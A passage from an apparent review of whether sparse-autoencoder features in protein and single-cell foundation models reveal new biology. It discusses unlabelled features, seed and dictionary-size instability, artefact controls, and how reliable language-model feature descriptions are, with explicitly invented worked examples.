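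Kendiukhov then tested the connections against real experiments. He paired the top genes of each starting feature with the top genes of the features it affected, and used the connection to predict whether turning down the first gene would lower or raise the second. He had reported in the study's preprint that 56.4 percent of these predictions were in the right direction, which seems slightly better than chance.

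The journal version shows why 50 percent is the wrong baseline. About 85 percent of the predictions were "lower", and so were 53 to 59 percent of the measured changes. Two unrelated lists with these proportions would agree more than half the time:

```
0.85 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 0.52
0.85 × 0.59 + 0.15 × 0.41 ≈ 0.56
```

The predictions were better than the correct baseline by 0.03 percentage points in K562 cells and by 0.35 points in RPE1, a line of non-cancerous cells, but slightly worse in human T cells. The strength of a connection was also almost unrelated to the size of the measured effect.

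Two results count partly against this view. In one, Kendiukhov checked whether strong connections simply joined strongly correlated genes, and found that correlation explained less than 1 percent of the differences in strength. The connections are therefore not a copy of a table of gene correlations. They could still reflect patterns that involve many genes at once, or steps that matter only to the network's own calculations.

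He also looked separately at pairs in which the first gene's protein is known to bind DNA near the second gene. For these, the advantage over the baseline rose to 0.89 points in K562 and 1.03 in RPE1, which he describes as a weak but detectable signal of direct regulation. But with 3,545 and 5,009 pairs, the standard errors would be about 0.8 and 0.7 points even if all the pairs were independent, so the rise could easily be chance.

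The predicted pairs themselves are stronger evidence of a signal, because they had about twice the normal rate of such DNA binding. However, the comparison covered more than 22,000 possible target genes, many of which may be inactive in these cells. Part of the difference may be because the models' features favour active genes.

### Motifs and contacts in protein models

The corresponding question for proteins is whether a language model that helps to predict structures has learned the physics of folding. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, compared three explanations of how ESM-2 helps to predict structures. The model might have learned physics, stored a template for each protein family, or stored many pairs of short motifs that usually touch each other in the folded protein.

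There was already reason to doubt that ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding, because it does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data. That should make no difference to a model that computes how a chain folds. The researchers added a test with 18 shortened proteins, each missing part of a folded domain. One was human myoglobin without two of its helices. Removing them would expose water-repelling amino acids that normally sit inside the protein, so the rest probably couldn't keep its usual shape. ESMFold, which predicts structures using ESM-2, still placed the remaining part almost exactly where it sits in the complete protein. AlphaFold2, which works from aligned sequences of related proteins, made the same mistake.

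To test whether ESM-2 relies on templates or motif pairs, Zhang and colleagues hid an entire protein except for two stretches of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded structure. They then revealed more of the sequence and noted when ESM-2 predicted the contact. For stretches 50 to 100 positions apart, revealing 22 neighbouring amino acids on the outer side of each was enough to restore half of the contacts. Revealing amino acids at random places worked much less well, although this should also help if ESM-2 were using a template for the whole family.

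ESM-2's predictions often changed suddenly as more neighbouring amino acids were revealed. In the bacterial protein SusD, it predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbours revealed on each side, but predicted the contact fully with 14. This looks more like recognising a stored pattern than calculating how a chain folds.

Later work has mostly refined this account. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues that capturing which amino acids are likely at each position is different from inferring the evolutionary relationships that produced them. The geometric features that Setlur and colleagues found do not rule out Zhang's explanation. Switching them off changed the predicted contacts in the expected direction, but so would switching off a feature that recognises one half of a stored motif pair.

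Such a model could still hold undescribed biology, because it could store a motif like the latch without any physics. Its dependence on related proteins is a bigger problem, because a motif that occurs in only a few known proteins might leave little trace in the model.

### Whether the results carry over

The strongest negative results concern orbits and single cells, so they are not direct evidence of what a protein model contains. Correlations also have different causes in different data. Two positions in a protein often vary together across evolution because they touch, so a mutation at one makes a matching change at the other useful. Two genes can be active together merely because both are needed in the same type of cell. The same kind of training could therefore bring a protein model closer to real mechanisms than a single-cell model. The nuclear tags that Adams et al. recovered support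 this, since those tags direct proteins into the nucleus. Posner and colleagues also accept that features in protein models correspond to binding sites and structural motifs.

Another reply is that single-cell models might learn regulation if their training included perturbed cells. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues tested this in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), using simulated cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network they had written. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million unperturbed cells, attached a second network called STATE that predicts responses to perturbations, and trained the two together on data that included a million perturbed cells, with every gene perturbed in some of them.

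The researchers then traced each prediction back to the inputs that contributed most to it. The scores for input genes recovered direct regulatory links only modestly, but better than expected from randomly rewired networks with the same number of links per gene (p = 0.001). The simulated measurements themselves reflected the network much more clearly than the model did.

In a more realistic test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used only the known links to the six genes that responded most to each perturbation. None of their methods then matched the true network significantly better than they matched the rewired ones. The methods had picked out genes that respond strongly but had not separated direct targets from genes further down the chain.

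Perturbation data therefore seem to help somewhat, but they don't guarantee that a model will learn the network. The model was also fairly weak. Averaged over all genes, its errors were larger than those of a baseline that always predicted the average perturbed cell (0.855 against 0.606). A more accurate model might learn more of the network.

The last reply is that the models do hold correlations, but that these can still be interesting. Kepler's ellipses described where planets go without explaining why, and they were a great discovery. Kendiukhov's circuits contain 29,864 connections between biological processes that his reference map of known biology doesn't link. He expects many to be artefacts of genes being regulated together, but offers them as hypotheses for experiments. Even such an artefact could be informative if nobody had noticed that the genes were regulated together.

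The value of such a correlation depends on how it is used. In the example with T, B and C, a doctor could measure B to find out whether C is active, even without having heard of T. But a drug that blocked B would have no effect on C.

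## What a feature without a label may be

People who hope to discover new biology tend to see an unlabelled feature as a lead, while those who think the models have mostly learned correlations expect it to be an accident of the data. Counting such features doesn't show which view is right. Three quarters of the features in *InterPLM*'s best layer matched no concept, but that could be the case whether they reflect a great deal of unknown biology or none.

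An unlabelled feature could represent something biologists have never described, like the invented latch. It could also represent known biology that the database leaves out, mix several familiar concepts, or reflect a technical artefact. Or it could have an ordinary explanation that the describer failed to find. Researchers can tell these cases apart to some extent by changing the database, the autoencoder, the model or the input, because the results differ from case to case.

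### Known biology that the database leaves out

If the database is at fault, the proteins that activate a feature should share something a specialist would recognise. Researchers can test this by looking the proteins up in other databases and asking people who work on them. Simon and Zou found the missing Nudix annotation this way. They found a similar case with feature f/436, which responds to a stretch of about 80 amino acids in enzymes of the peptidase S1 family. Swiss-Prot listed no such domain for one protein that activated the feature, but InterPro did.

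Sometimes a feature has no label because the database lacks a category for it. Feature f/8386 responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil with a pattern that repeats every six amino acids. Structural biologists have a name for this shape, but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate it, so matching against its annotations could not have named the feature correctly.

Even after Kendiukhov checked five databases, 41 to 55 percent of the features in each layer of his Geneformer atlas remained unlabelled. In four of the layers, he grouped the unlabelled features by how many of their top genes they shared. Only 2 to 3 percent formed groups of their own, and these included genes for ribosomal proteins and for assembling mitochondrial complexes. Biologists know both processes well, so the database matching seems to have missed some known biology.

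Kendiukhov also found that 95 to 98.5 percent of the unlabelled features tended to be active together with labelled ones. This is weak evidence that they belong to known processes, because he had sorted nearly all features in each layer into just 6 to 12 groups, and an unlabelled feature was almost certain to share a group with a labelled one. He concludes only that most unlabelled features are not random noise.

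A match can also be too weak to explain a feature, as with most of Setlur and colleagues' geometric annotations. On held-out proteins, 82 percent of those in layer 4 had an area under the precision-recall curve below 0.3, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01. Such a feature is related to a known shape, but most of what activates it remains unexplained.

### Features that mix or split familiar concepts

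A mixed feature activates on groups of examples with nothing obvious in common. ESMC's feature 9, for example, activates on collagen repeats and membrane-spanning helices. Training the autoencoder again is one way to find out whether the mixture comes from the model or from the autoencoder.

Training starts from random parameters, which depend on a number called the seed. Researchers can train a second autoencoder on the same activations with a different seed, and look for each feature of the first dictionary in the second. They compare the features' directions d₁ and d₂ by cosine similarity:

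```
similarity = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ × ‖d₂‖)
```

The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. By a common rule, two features count as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. Two random directions, each a list of 320 numbers, usually have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero, so few unrelated features would reach 0.7 by chance.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied this test to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Of the 131,000 features in a dictionary trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent had a counterpart under a second seed. For a smaller model and dictionary, the figure was 42 percent. Across nine training runs on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with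 top-k. If the same is true for biological models, the dictionaries for ESMC, Geneformer and scGPT, which all use top-k, may be particularly sensitive to the seed.

A feature that does not recur across training runs may still be worth keeping. One that appeared with only a single random seed responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Paulo and Belrose therefore think any one training run misses some interpretable features.

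In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. Unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the autoencoders' reconstructions or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency.

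However, the unstable features of one run, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, though each run divided the region differently. An undescribed biological quantity could occupy such a region. No single feature would then recur, even though the model represented the quantity every time, so researchers would have to compare whole sets of features across runs to find it.

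Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but it may not always be necessary. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), six statistics from a single run predicted which features would recur in other runs with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

Changing the dictionary size is another way to test whether a feature is a natural unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, did this on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction loss. If the loss fell, the feature added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already held that information in other features, and the reconstruction counted it twice. They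 found many features of both kinds.

Larger dictionaries also combined concepts that smaller ones kept apart. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features for combinations such as "blue square" need only one active at a time, so the sparsity rule favours the nine. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

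This affects the count of unknowns, because a combination of two familiar concepts can easily go unlabelled. For example, a feature might respond to every zinc-binding site in membrane proteins and to nothing else. If a tenth of all zinc-binding domains are in membrane proteins, the feature's precision for "zinc-binding" is 1 and its recall is 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. *InterPLM*'s rule would leave it unlabelled, although a biologist would understand it at once. A larger dictionary could contain many more such features without the model having learned anything new. The percentages from language models may not apply to models of proteins or cells, but the biological dictionaries share the sparsity rule that favours combining concepts.

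### Artefacts of the data or the method

An artefact may track the laboratory batch, a protein's length, its overall mix of amino acids, or the number of its close relatives in the training data. It may also come from the structure of the input rather than from anything the model learned.

To test whether features are artefacts of the input, researchers randomise the model's parameters, train a new autoencoder on the resulting activations, and label its features in the usual way. Any kind of feature that still appears doesn't require a trained model. In a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled parameters, Simon and Zou still found features that detect single amino acids, but none that matched Swiss-Prot concepts.

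The same control was less reassuring for language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, automated descriptions of features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained models, particularly for the larger models.

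The two results are compatible. The features from randomised language models mostly responded to one word or a few, like the amino acid detectors in the shuffled ESM-2. A description such as "responds to the word *the*" can score very well, but a match to a zinc finger requires a pattern of several amino acids. So a high-scoring description of an unlabelled protein feature is weak evidence that the model has learned anything, unless the pattern it describes is too complex to appear in a randomised copy of the model.

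In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and worked just as well for targeted edits to the model's behaviour. The directions were not entirely random, since a similarity of 0.8 lets them turn by up to 37 degrees, but features can evidently pass the usual checks even if the autoencoder has not found the model's own concepts.

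Matched controls deal with more specific artefacts. To test whether a feature merely responds to glycine-rich stretches, a researcher can check whether it is equally active on other stretches with the same amount of glycine. To keep large protein families from dominating the results, Setlur and colleagues grouped proteins with at least 30 percent identical sequence and used at most one from each group.

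Tests of single-cell features should also control for how much people have studied each gene. The standard overlap test treats all genes as equally likely to appear in a gene set, but well-studied genes appear in hundreds of sets and little-studied ones in hardly any. A feature whose top 20 genes are little studied will probably stay unlabelled even if those genes work together. A fairer test would compare them with random groups of genes that have equally few annotations and similar expression levels. If the feature's genes overlap with known gene sets more than the random groups do, the label is probably missing more because of gaps in the database than because of the feature itself.

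### Explanations that the describer missed

Some features may lack a label only because the describer looked at the wrong evidence. People usually start with a feature's strongest examples, which show what activates it but not which similar inputs fail to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a language model's features respond to similar texts. They gave a second language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it for 10 similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges found the new texts that failed to activate a feature nearly as similar to the originals as other texts that did, so poor similarity does not explain the failures.

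Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. A protein feature with low sensitivity could easily go without a label. For example, a feature that responds only to zinc fingers but misses 70 percent of them has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46, just below *InterPLM*'s cut-off. Researchers could test the sensitivity of protein features by using relatives of the activating proteins, or by changing amino acids that should not matter.

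Other features may not correspond to any meaning in the input, because their role is to help the model with a later step. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used the parameters of language models to calculate which words each feature promotes. In two versions of Gemma-2, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent set of words, such as *cold*, *frozen* and *refrigerated*, though the share depends on cut-offs that the researchers set partly by inspection. A feature outside this group may influence which other positions in the text the model takes information from. A describer who looked for a shared meaning in that feature's examples would either find none or invent one.

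The coherent features were least common in the middle layers of Gemma-2. Geneformer shows a similar dip: 59 percent of features have labels in its first layer, 45 percent in the middle and 56 percent a little later. Kendiukhov suggests that the middle layers hold intermediate steps that don't correspond to any single biological term. If so, many of the unlabelled features there are steps in the model's computation rather than undiscovered biology.

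Interventions can reveal such roles. *InterPLM* describes several features that respond to the amino acid glycine. Three of them are most active in collagen-like regions, where every third amino acid is a glycine. When Simon and Zou turned up these three at a single glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability three positions further along. When they turned up ordinary glycine features instead, only the prediction at the same position changed. Someone who looked only at which amino acids activated each feature could have called all of them glycine detectors.

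An intervention needs a control, because almost any disturbance changes a model's output somewhat. When Liu and Deng switched off a feature that promoted certain words, they also switched off another feature of matched size at the same position. The word-promoting feature had the larger effect on the expected word in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Finding no effect is harder to interpret. Kendiukhov switched off 50 features in scGPT, and the typical feature affected the genes in its label no more than it affected other genes. But he had lost the original expression levels and gave every gene the same value, which may explain the result.

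Researchers who intervene only on labelled features will also miss important ones. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), 40 percent of the features with the most connections to others had no biological annotation. That is close to the unlabelled share of all Geneformer features, so lacking a label doesn't seem to make a feature unimportant to the model. An unlabelled feature could still be a step in the calculation that corresponds to nothing in a cell.

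### What would be left for new biology

A feature for the latch, or at least the region containing it, would recur across seeds and dictionary sizes. The feature would be missing from a randomised model. It would activate on the same pattern in unrelated proteins, and no database would list that pattern and no specialist would recognise it. Switching the feature off would change ESM-2's predictions at latches more than switching off a matched feature would.

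None of these results would prove that latches are biological. If a common laboratory error had added the same short stretch to thousands of training sequences, a feature for that stretch would behave in the same way, because the model would have learned it too. A researcher would have to check for latches in sequences that other laboratories had obtained by other methods. The unexplained CHO features predict a laboratory outcome, which is some evidence that they aren't noise, but they could still be mixtures or known biology that nobody recognised.

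### A thousand unlabelled features

An invented example shows how much the quality of the tests matters. Suppose that of 1,000 unlabelled features, 300 represent known biology missing from the database, 250 are mixtures, 250 are artefacts, 180 have explanations that the describer missed, and 20 represent undescribed biology. Researchers run four tests in turn, one for each of the four ordinary explanations. Each test removes 90 percent of the features it targets, but also wrongly removes 5 percent of the others.

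After the check against other databases, about 695 features remain. Retraining with other seeds and dictionary sizes reduces this to 458, and the controls for artefacts to 244. Further descriptions and interventions leave 100 candidates, of which 16 represent undescribed biology:

```
undescribed:  20 × 0.95⁴         ≈ 16
all others:   980 × 0.10 × 0.95³ ≈ 84
```

Different error rates would give very different results.

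| Each test catches | Each test wrongly removes | Candidates left | Undescribed biology among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 25 | 16 |
| 90% | 5% | 100 | 16 |
| 70% | 5% | 268 | 16 |
| 90% | 20% | 58 | 8 |

The number of candidates is a poor measure of how much undescribed biology there is. If none of the 1,000 features represented undescribed biology, the tests with 90 and 5 percent error rates would still leave 86 candidates instead of 100. With tests that catch 70 percent, a laboratory would have to follow up about 17 candidates for every real one.

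The calculation also assumes that a test is equally likely to remove any feature by mistake. This is probably not true of seed tests, because Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequently active features tended not to recur. If retraining wrongly removed 60 percent of the undescribed features because they were rare, the 91 surviving candidates would include only 7 of the 20.

Researchers could estimate these error rates by hiding some known answers. For example, they could delete every zinc-finger annotation from the database and count how many zinc-finger features the tests wrongly removed. They could also add features from a randomised model and count how many passed. These counts would provide measured error rates for the table, but the tests would probably do worse on rarer motifs, because zinc fingers are common and well studied.

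### Biology that never becomes a feature

All of these tests start with a feature, but a model could represent something undescribed for which the autoencoder never learns a feature. An autoencoder is trained to lower its average reconstruction loss, and a rare concept contributes little to the average. Suppose a latch feature would lower the loss by 5 at each latch, but latches occupy only one position in 100,000. The average loss would fall by 0.00005. A feature that splits zinc-binding sites more finely might lower the loss by only 0.1, but at one position in 1,000, so the average would fall by 0.0001. Training would therefore favor using the next feature for zinc.

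Korznikov and colleagues measured the effect on artificial activations, which were lists of 100 numbers generated from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 features on these lists. When all directions were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. In a more realistic version, the most common directions were active about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. Top-k then recovered 43 percent, and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common.

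All four designs still accounted for 71 percent of the variation, so a design can reconstruct the data fairly well while losing most of the concepts. Many undescribed motifs are probably undescribed because they are rare. If so, the artificial data suggest that they are especially likely to be missed. Repeating the experiment with real protein activations and a planted motif would be a useful test.

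Undescribed biology could also be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Geneformer's features leave 15 to 23 percent of the variation unexplained, and scGPT's leave about 6 to 14 percent. This remainder may be mostly noise, but its size doesn't show whether it contains anything biologically important.

Parsan and colleagues tested what a reconstruction preserves by using it to predict protein structures. When they gave ESMFold only the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, its predictions for 17 proteins were off by an average of 2.9 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The error was 3.2 ångströms with the autoencoder's reconstruction of that layer, and 15.1 with no information from ESM-2. The features therefore kept nearly everything that mattered for the overall shape of these proteins. But a motif that occurs in one protein in a thousand would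 probably not appear among 17, and losing it might barely affect the shape.

Researchers could search the remainder by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation and training a probe on the result. If the probe predicted a laboratory outcome on new proteins, the autoencoder must have missed something relevant. Researchers would then have to interpret the probe's direction in the remainder as they would an unlabelled feature.

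## Whether automated descriptions can go beyond the literature

Even if a biological model has a clean feature for something undescribed, somebody still has to put it into words. Language models learned their biology from papers, textbooks and databases, so a language model used to describe features may share the limits of the people who wrote those sources. It could still retrieve a concept that biologists know but the researcher doesn't, or combine known concepts into a description that nobody has written before. Introducing a concept for which biology has no term would be much harder.

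### Retrieving, combining and introducing concepts

The evidence for retrieval is good. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, asked GPT-4 to name 300 gene sets from experiments, similar to the lists researchers use to name the features of single-cell models. The standard overlap test found no adequate match in the Gene Ontology for 260 of the sets, but GPT-4 confidently named 97 of these. One was a cluster of 13 proteins that shared only one gene with the best-matching term. GPT-4 named it "Endosomal Sorting and Trafficking" because most of the proteins belong to families that sort cargo inside the cell.

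Four scientists then checked 403 sentences of GPT-4's reasoning about 20 of the sets and verified 354 (88 percent) in the literature. Most of the underlying facts were therefore already published, even though the Gene Ontology had not grouped them under one heading.

The same may be true of the glycosyltransferase features that Claude described for Simon and Zou. Reviewers of *InterPLM* on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, noted that most of the proteins activating one of these features had only text-based evidence of being glycosyltransferases, and asked where that text came from. They also asked whether a BLAST search would have supplied the missing Nudix annotation, in which case the features and their descriptions would only have saved someone that search.

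There is also decent evidence that describers can combine concepts. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), Claude described features of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. One description was "Asn at coiled-coil helix boundaries". Asparagines that activated the feature were 33.6 times as likely as asparagines in general to be in the annotated context, although the feature was active at fewer than 20 positions. Structural biologists know every term in the description, but no database has an entry for the combination.

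A describer might seem to combine concepts when it is only repeating facts from its training data about a well-known protein. *SeqMaestro* (2026) tested this with a system in which a language model proposes sequence patterns that might explain data, in this case data on PTBP1, a protein that regulates how cells cut and rejoin RNA. When the instructions named PTBP1, 84 percent of the proposed patterns referred to it. When they didn't, only 6 of 3,569 referred to a protein of this kind, yet the system recovered the known biology about as well from the data. So a language model can build a description from evidence without being told what to expect, but it may succeed only when the answer resembles something in its training data.

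None of these studies includes an example of a describer introducing a new concept. A describer could notice the invented latch and describe its shape, but neither the activating sequences nor the literature would contain a statement of what latches do in a cell.

### What a description score measures

Researchers usually score a description by simulation, in which a language model uses the description to predict the feature's activations. Heap and colleagues describe two alternatives that take less compute. In detection, a language model picks out the examples that contain an activation. In fuzzing, it sees examples with certain words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. All three methods test where a feature is active, not what the activating pattern does in an organism.

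Suppose every latch in the database happens to be in an enzyme that cuts sugar chains, at the place where the enzyme holds the chain. One describer names the feature after its sequence pattern, "turn with a fixed glycine", while another names it after its biochemical role, "sugar-holding site".

| Protein | Actual activation | Predicted from "turn with a fixed glycine" | Predicted from "sugar-holding site" |
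|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar-cutting enzyme with a latch | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| A second such enzyme | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Unrelated protein | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another unrelated protein | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation on the available proteins** | | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Designed protein with a latch that can't hold sugar | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Designed sugar-holding site without a latch | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Correlation on all six** | | 0.99 | 0.33 |

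The descriptions score exactly the same on the available proteins, and more proteins of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. The two designed sequences show that the feature responds to the turn, but they don't show what latches are for. The turn may hold the sugar in natural enzymes, or it may anchor the enzyme to a membrane, with the sugar next to it by coincidence. In the second case, "sugar-holding site" would be wrong about the biology, despite its score of 0.98 on every protein in the database.

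Something similar happened with a much simpler behaviour of the smallest ESM-2 model. Cells start nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, and when the first position is hidden, the model predicts it. The model could be recognising evidence in the rest of the sequence, or it could be defaulting to methionine at the first position. Both explanations make the same prediction for ordinary proteins. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) therefore tested 500 sequences that begin with a different amino acid, and the model still predicted methionine for most of them. It did the same for 57 of 63 sequences in a mixed set that included shuffled proteins and random strings. The six exceptions each consisted of a single repeated amino acid. A default explains these results far better than recognition of evidence in the sequence.

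Sparse autoencoders may make such confusions more likely. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a complex behaviour reliably comes with a simple verbal cue. Sparsity can then favour a feature for the cue and suppress the rest of the behaviour, which is more varied. The same problem could arise with a biochemical role that many different sequences can fulfil but that usually comes with one short motif. The feature would respond to the motif, but a describer familiar with the role might name the feature after the role.

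### Attempts to prove descriptions wrong

Jedryszek and Crook ran the most careful test of descriptions of protein features. They sampled 150 features from the middle of Boltz-1, of which 141 were usable. For each usable feature, they gave a language model four stretches of protein that activated it and one that didn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. The model was right at least half of the time for 17 features, compared with the one time in five expected from guessing.

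They then split each of the 17 descriptions into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context. For example, "Proline at structural boundaries" includes the claims that the feature responds to proline and that these prolines are at structural boundaries. To check the context claim, they compared the activating positions only with other positions that have the same amino acid. Otherwise, a feature that responds to any cysteine would seem to detect zinc-binding sites, because these sites contain many cysteines.

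| Description | Enrichment for the amino acid | Enrichment for the context | Context claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic histidine of the HRD motif | 39.7 times | 114 times | held |
| Zinc-binding histidine or cysteine | 22.8 times | 13.0 times | held |
| Glycine in loops | 14.6 times | 1.13 times | held |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 18.2 times | 0.94 times | failed |
| Leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix | 7.0 times | 0.77 times | failed |

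All 17 claims about amino acids held, as expected, since the amino acids were highlighted in the describer's input. Of the 16 context claims that could be checked, 11 held. Two of the five failures rest on very few positions and may be inconclusive. The proline description is clearly wrong because the describer added a biological setting. The feature is essentially a proline detector, responding to 86.5 percent of all prolines in the data, wherever they are.

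The odd-one-out test could not have detected this. A crude rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3 percent of trials, slightly more often than the language model, which was right in 34.3 percent. In 150 trials where the odd one out had the same main amino acid as the others, the language model was right in only 15.3 percent, no better than guessing.

Simulation scores can also be too high. Ten of the 17 features activate on their usual amino acid only in special contexts, and even at a low threshold they cover at most 18 percent of its occurrences. Jedryszek and Crook calculated how well one could predict these features by assuming that they activate on every occurrence. The median correlation was 0.47 on a common mix of five strongly activating stretches and five random ones, but only 0.08 on random stretches alone. A description that leaves out the context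 can therefore score well if the sample contains few of the places where the feature is inactive.

Work on language models has found similar faults. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, note that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. They look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, which are more likely than random sentences to expose a bad description. In the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues, eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 activated on none of the new texts. For three of them, the cause may be the way the new texts began.

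Checks like these improve on a single score, but they rely on existing annotations. Jedryszek and Crook could test "zinc-binding" because Swiss-Prot records zinc-binding sites. Parts of four descriptions matched no available category, so those parts went unscored. A claim about an undescribed function would also go unscored, and Jedryszek and Crook suggest that such claims may need laboratory experiments.

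### Names for random lists of genes

A describer that always produces a plausible name is especially risky for unlabelled features, because there is no correct name to check its answer against. Almost any 20 human genes will include a few involved in signalling, metabolism or stress, and a fluent writer can make a theme out of those. The simplest test is to give a language model unrelated genes and see whether it still proposes a theme.

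Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues tested five language models on 100 gene sets from the Gene Ontology and two altered versions of each, one with half of the genes replaced at random and one that was entirely random. They told the models they could answer "System of unrelated proteins", with a confidence of zero. GPT-4 gave that answer for 87 percent of the random sets and named a process for the other 13 percent. The standard overlap test found nothing significant in 85 percent. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct had the same instructions but often confidently named processes for the random sets.

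Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in a larger experiment, reported in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*. They gradually replaced the genes in 4,146 sets with random ones and asked GPT-4o for up to five functions per set at each stage. At each stage, it produced at least 20,548 of a possible 20,730 names, so at least 99 percent of the sets got a name even when all of the genes were random. Its average confidence fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. The two studies used different instructions and models, so it is hard to say why GPT-4 refused so much more often. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

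Tan and colleagues also built a check that works much better than the model's own confidence. They turned the proposed function and published descriptions of each gene into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The proposed function passes if its list is clearly closer to those of the genes in the set than to those of other genes.

| Share of genes replaced at random | Average confidence of GPT-4o | Names that passed the check |
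|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 83.2% |
| Half | not given here | 43.2% |
| All | 0.69 | 6.4% |

Checking each name against what people have already written about the genes would remove most invented names for features of single-cell models. But a correct name for an undiscovered function would probably fail this check too.

Scoring by agreement with curators has the same drawback. *GeneAgent* (2024) describes an agent that checks its proposed names against databases and revises them. Over 1,106 gene sets, its names were closer to the curated ones than GPT-4's were, and 15 matched exactly, compared with 3 of GPT-4's. Checking against databases is useful for preventing errors, but under this scoring an agent would lose points for correctly noticing something the curators missed.

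### Allowing the answer "currently unknown"

One proposed remedy is to replace the single description of each feature with a fuller record. The describer would list the evidence for and against its description, along with the nearest known concept, and could mark the feature's function as "currently unknown".

For the latch feature, the evidence might be that it responds to a glycine in the same kind of turn in many unrelated proteins. The evidence against calling it copper-binding would be that it does not respond to copper-binding domains without the turn. The record would still list "copper-binding domain" as the nearest known concept and give the function as unknown. This record would be far more useful to a biologist than the label "copper-binding", which leaves out the reason to investigate the feature.

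Parts of this already exist. The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando reports competing descriptions when several perform about equally well. *ELISA (Embedding-Linked Interactive Single-cell Agent)*, a system for single-cell data, separates what the data show from the language model's interpretation because of the risk of plausible but unsupported claims.

Allowing the answer "unknown" will not help much if the scoring discourages it. "Unknown" predicts no activations, so it scores zero, whereas even a poor guess may correlate slightly with the feature. A pipeline that keeps the best-scoring description will therefore keep the guess, unless descriptions must also meet a minimum standard.

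*RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that folds proteins and predicts their functions, applies a rule of this kind to database labels. A feature gets a label only if it predicts the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. Under this rule, 13.7 percent of features got a label, compared with 1.1 percent in the untrained dictionary. The rest stayed unlabelled, though some names would surely have fitted them loosely.

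A describer could also answer "unknown" too often. Researchers would have to test it on random examples, where "unknown" is correct, and on features for well-known concepts whose annotations they had hidden, where "unknown" is wrong.

### Putting activations directly into words

All of these describers look at examples from the outside. Some researchers instead train a language model to report what an activation means. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do this by adding a feature's direction to the language model's own activations while it reads a fixed request for an explanation:

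```
h' = h + α · n · v / ‖v‖
```

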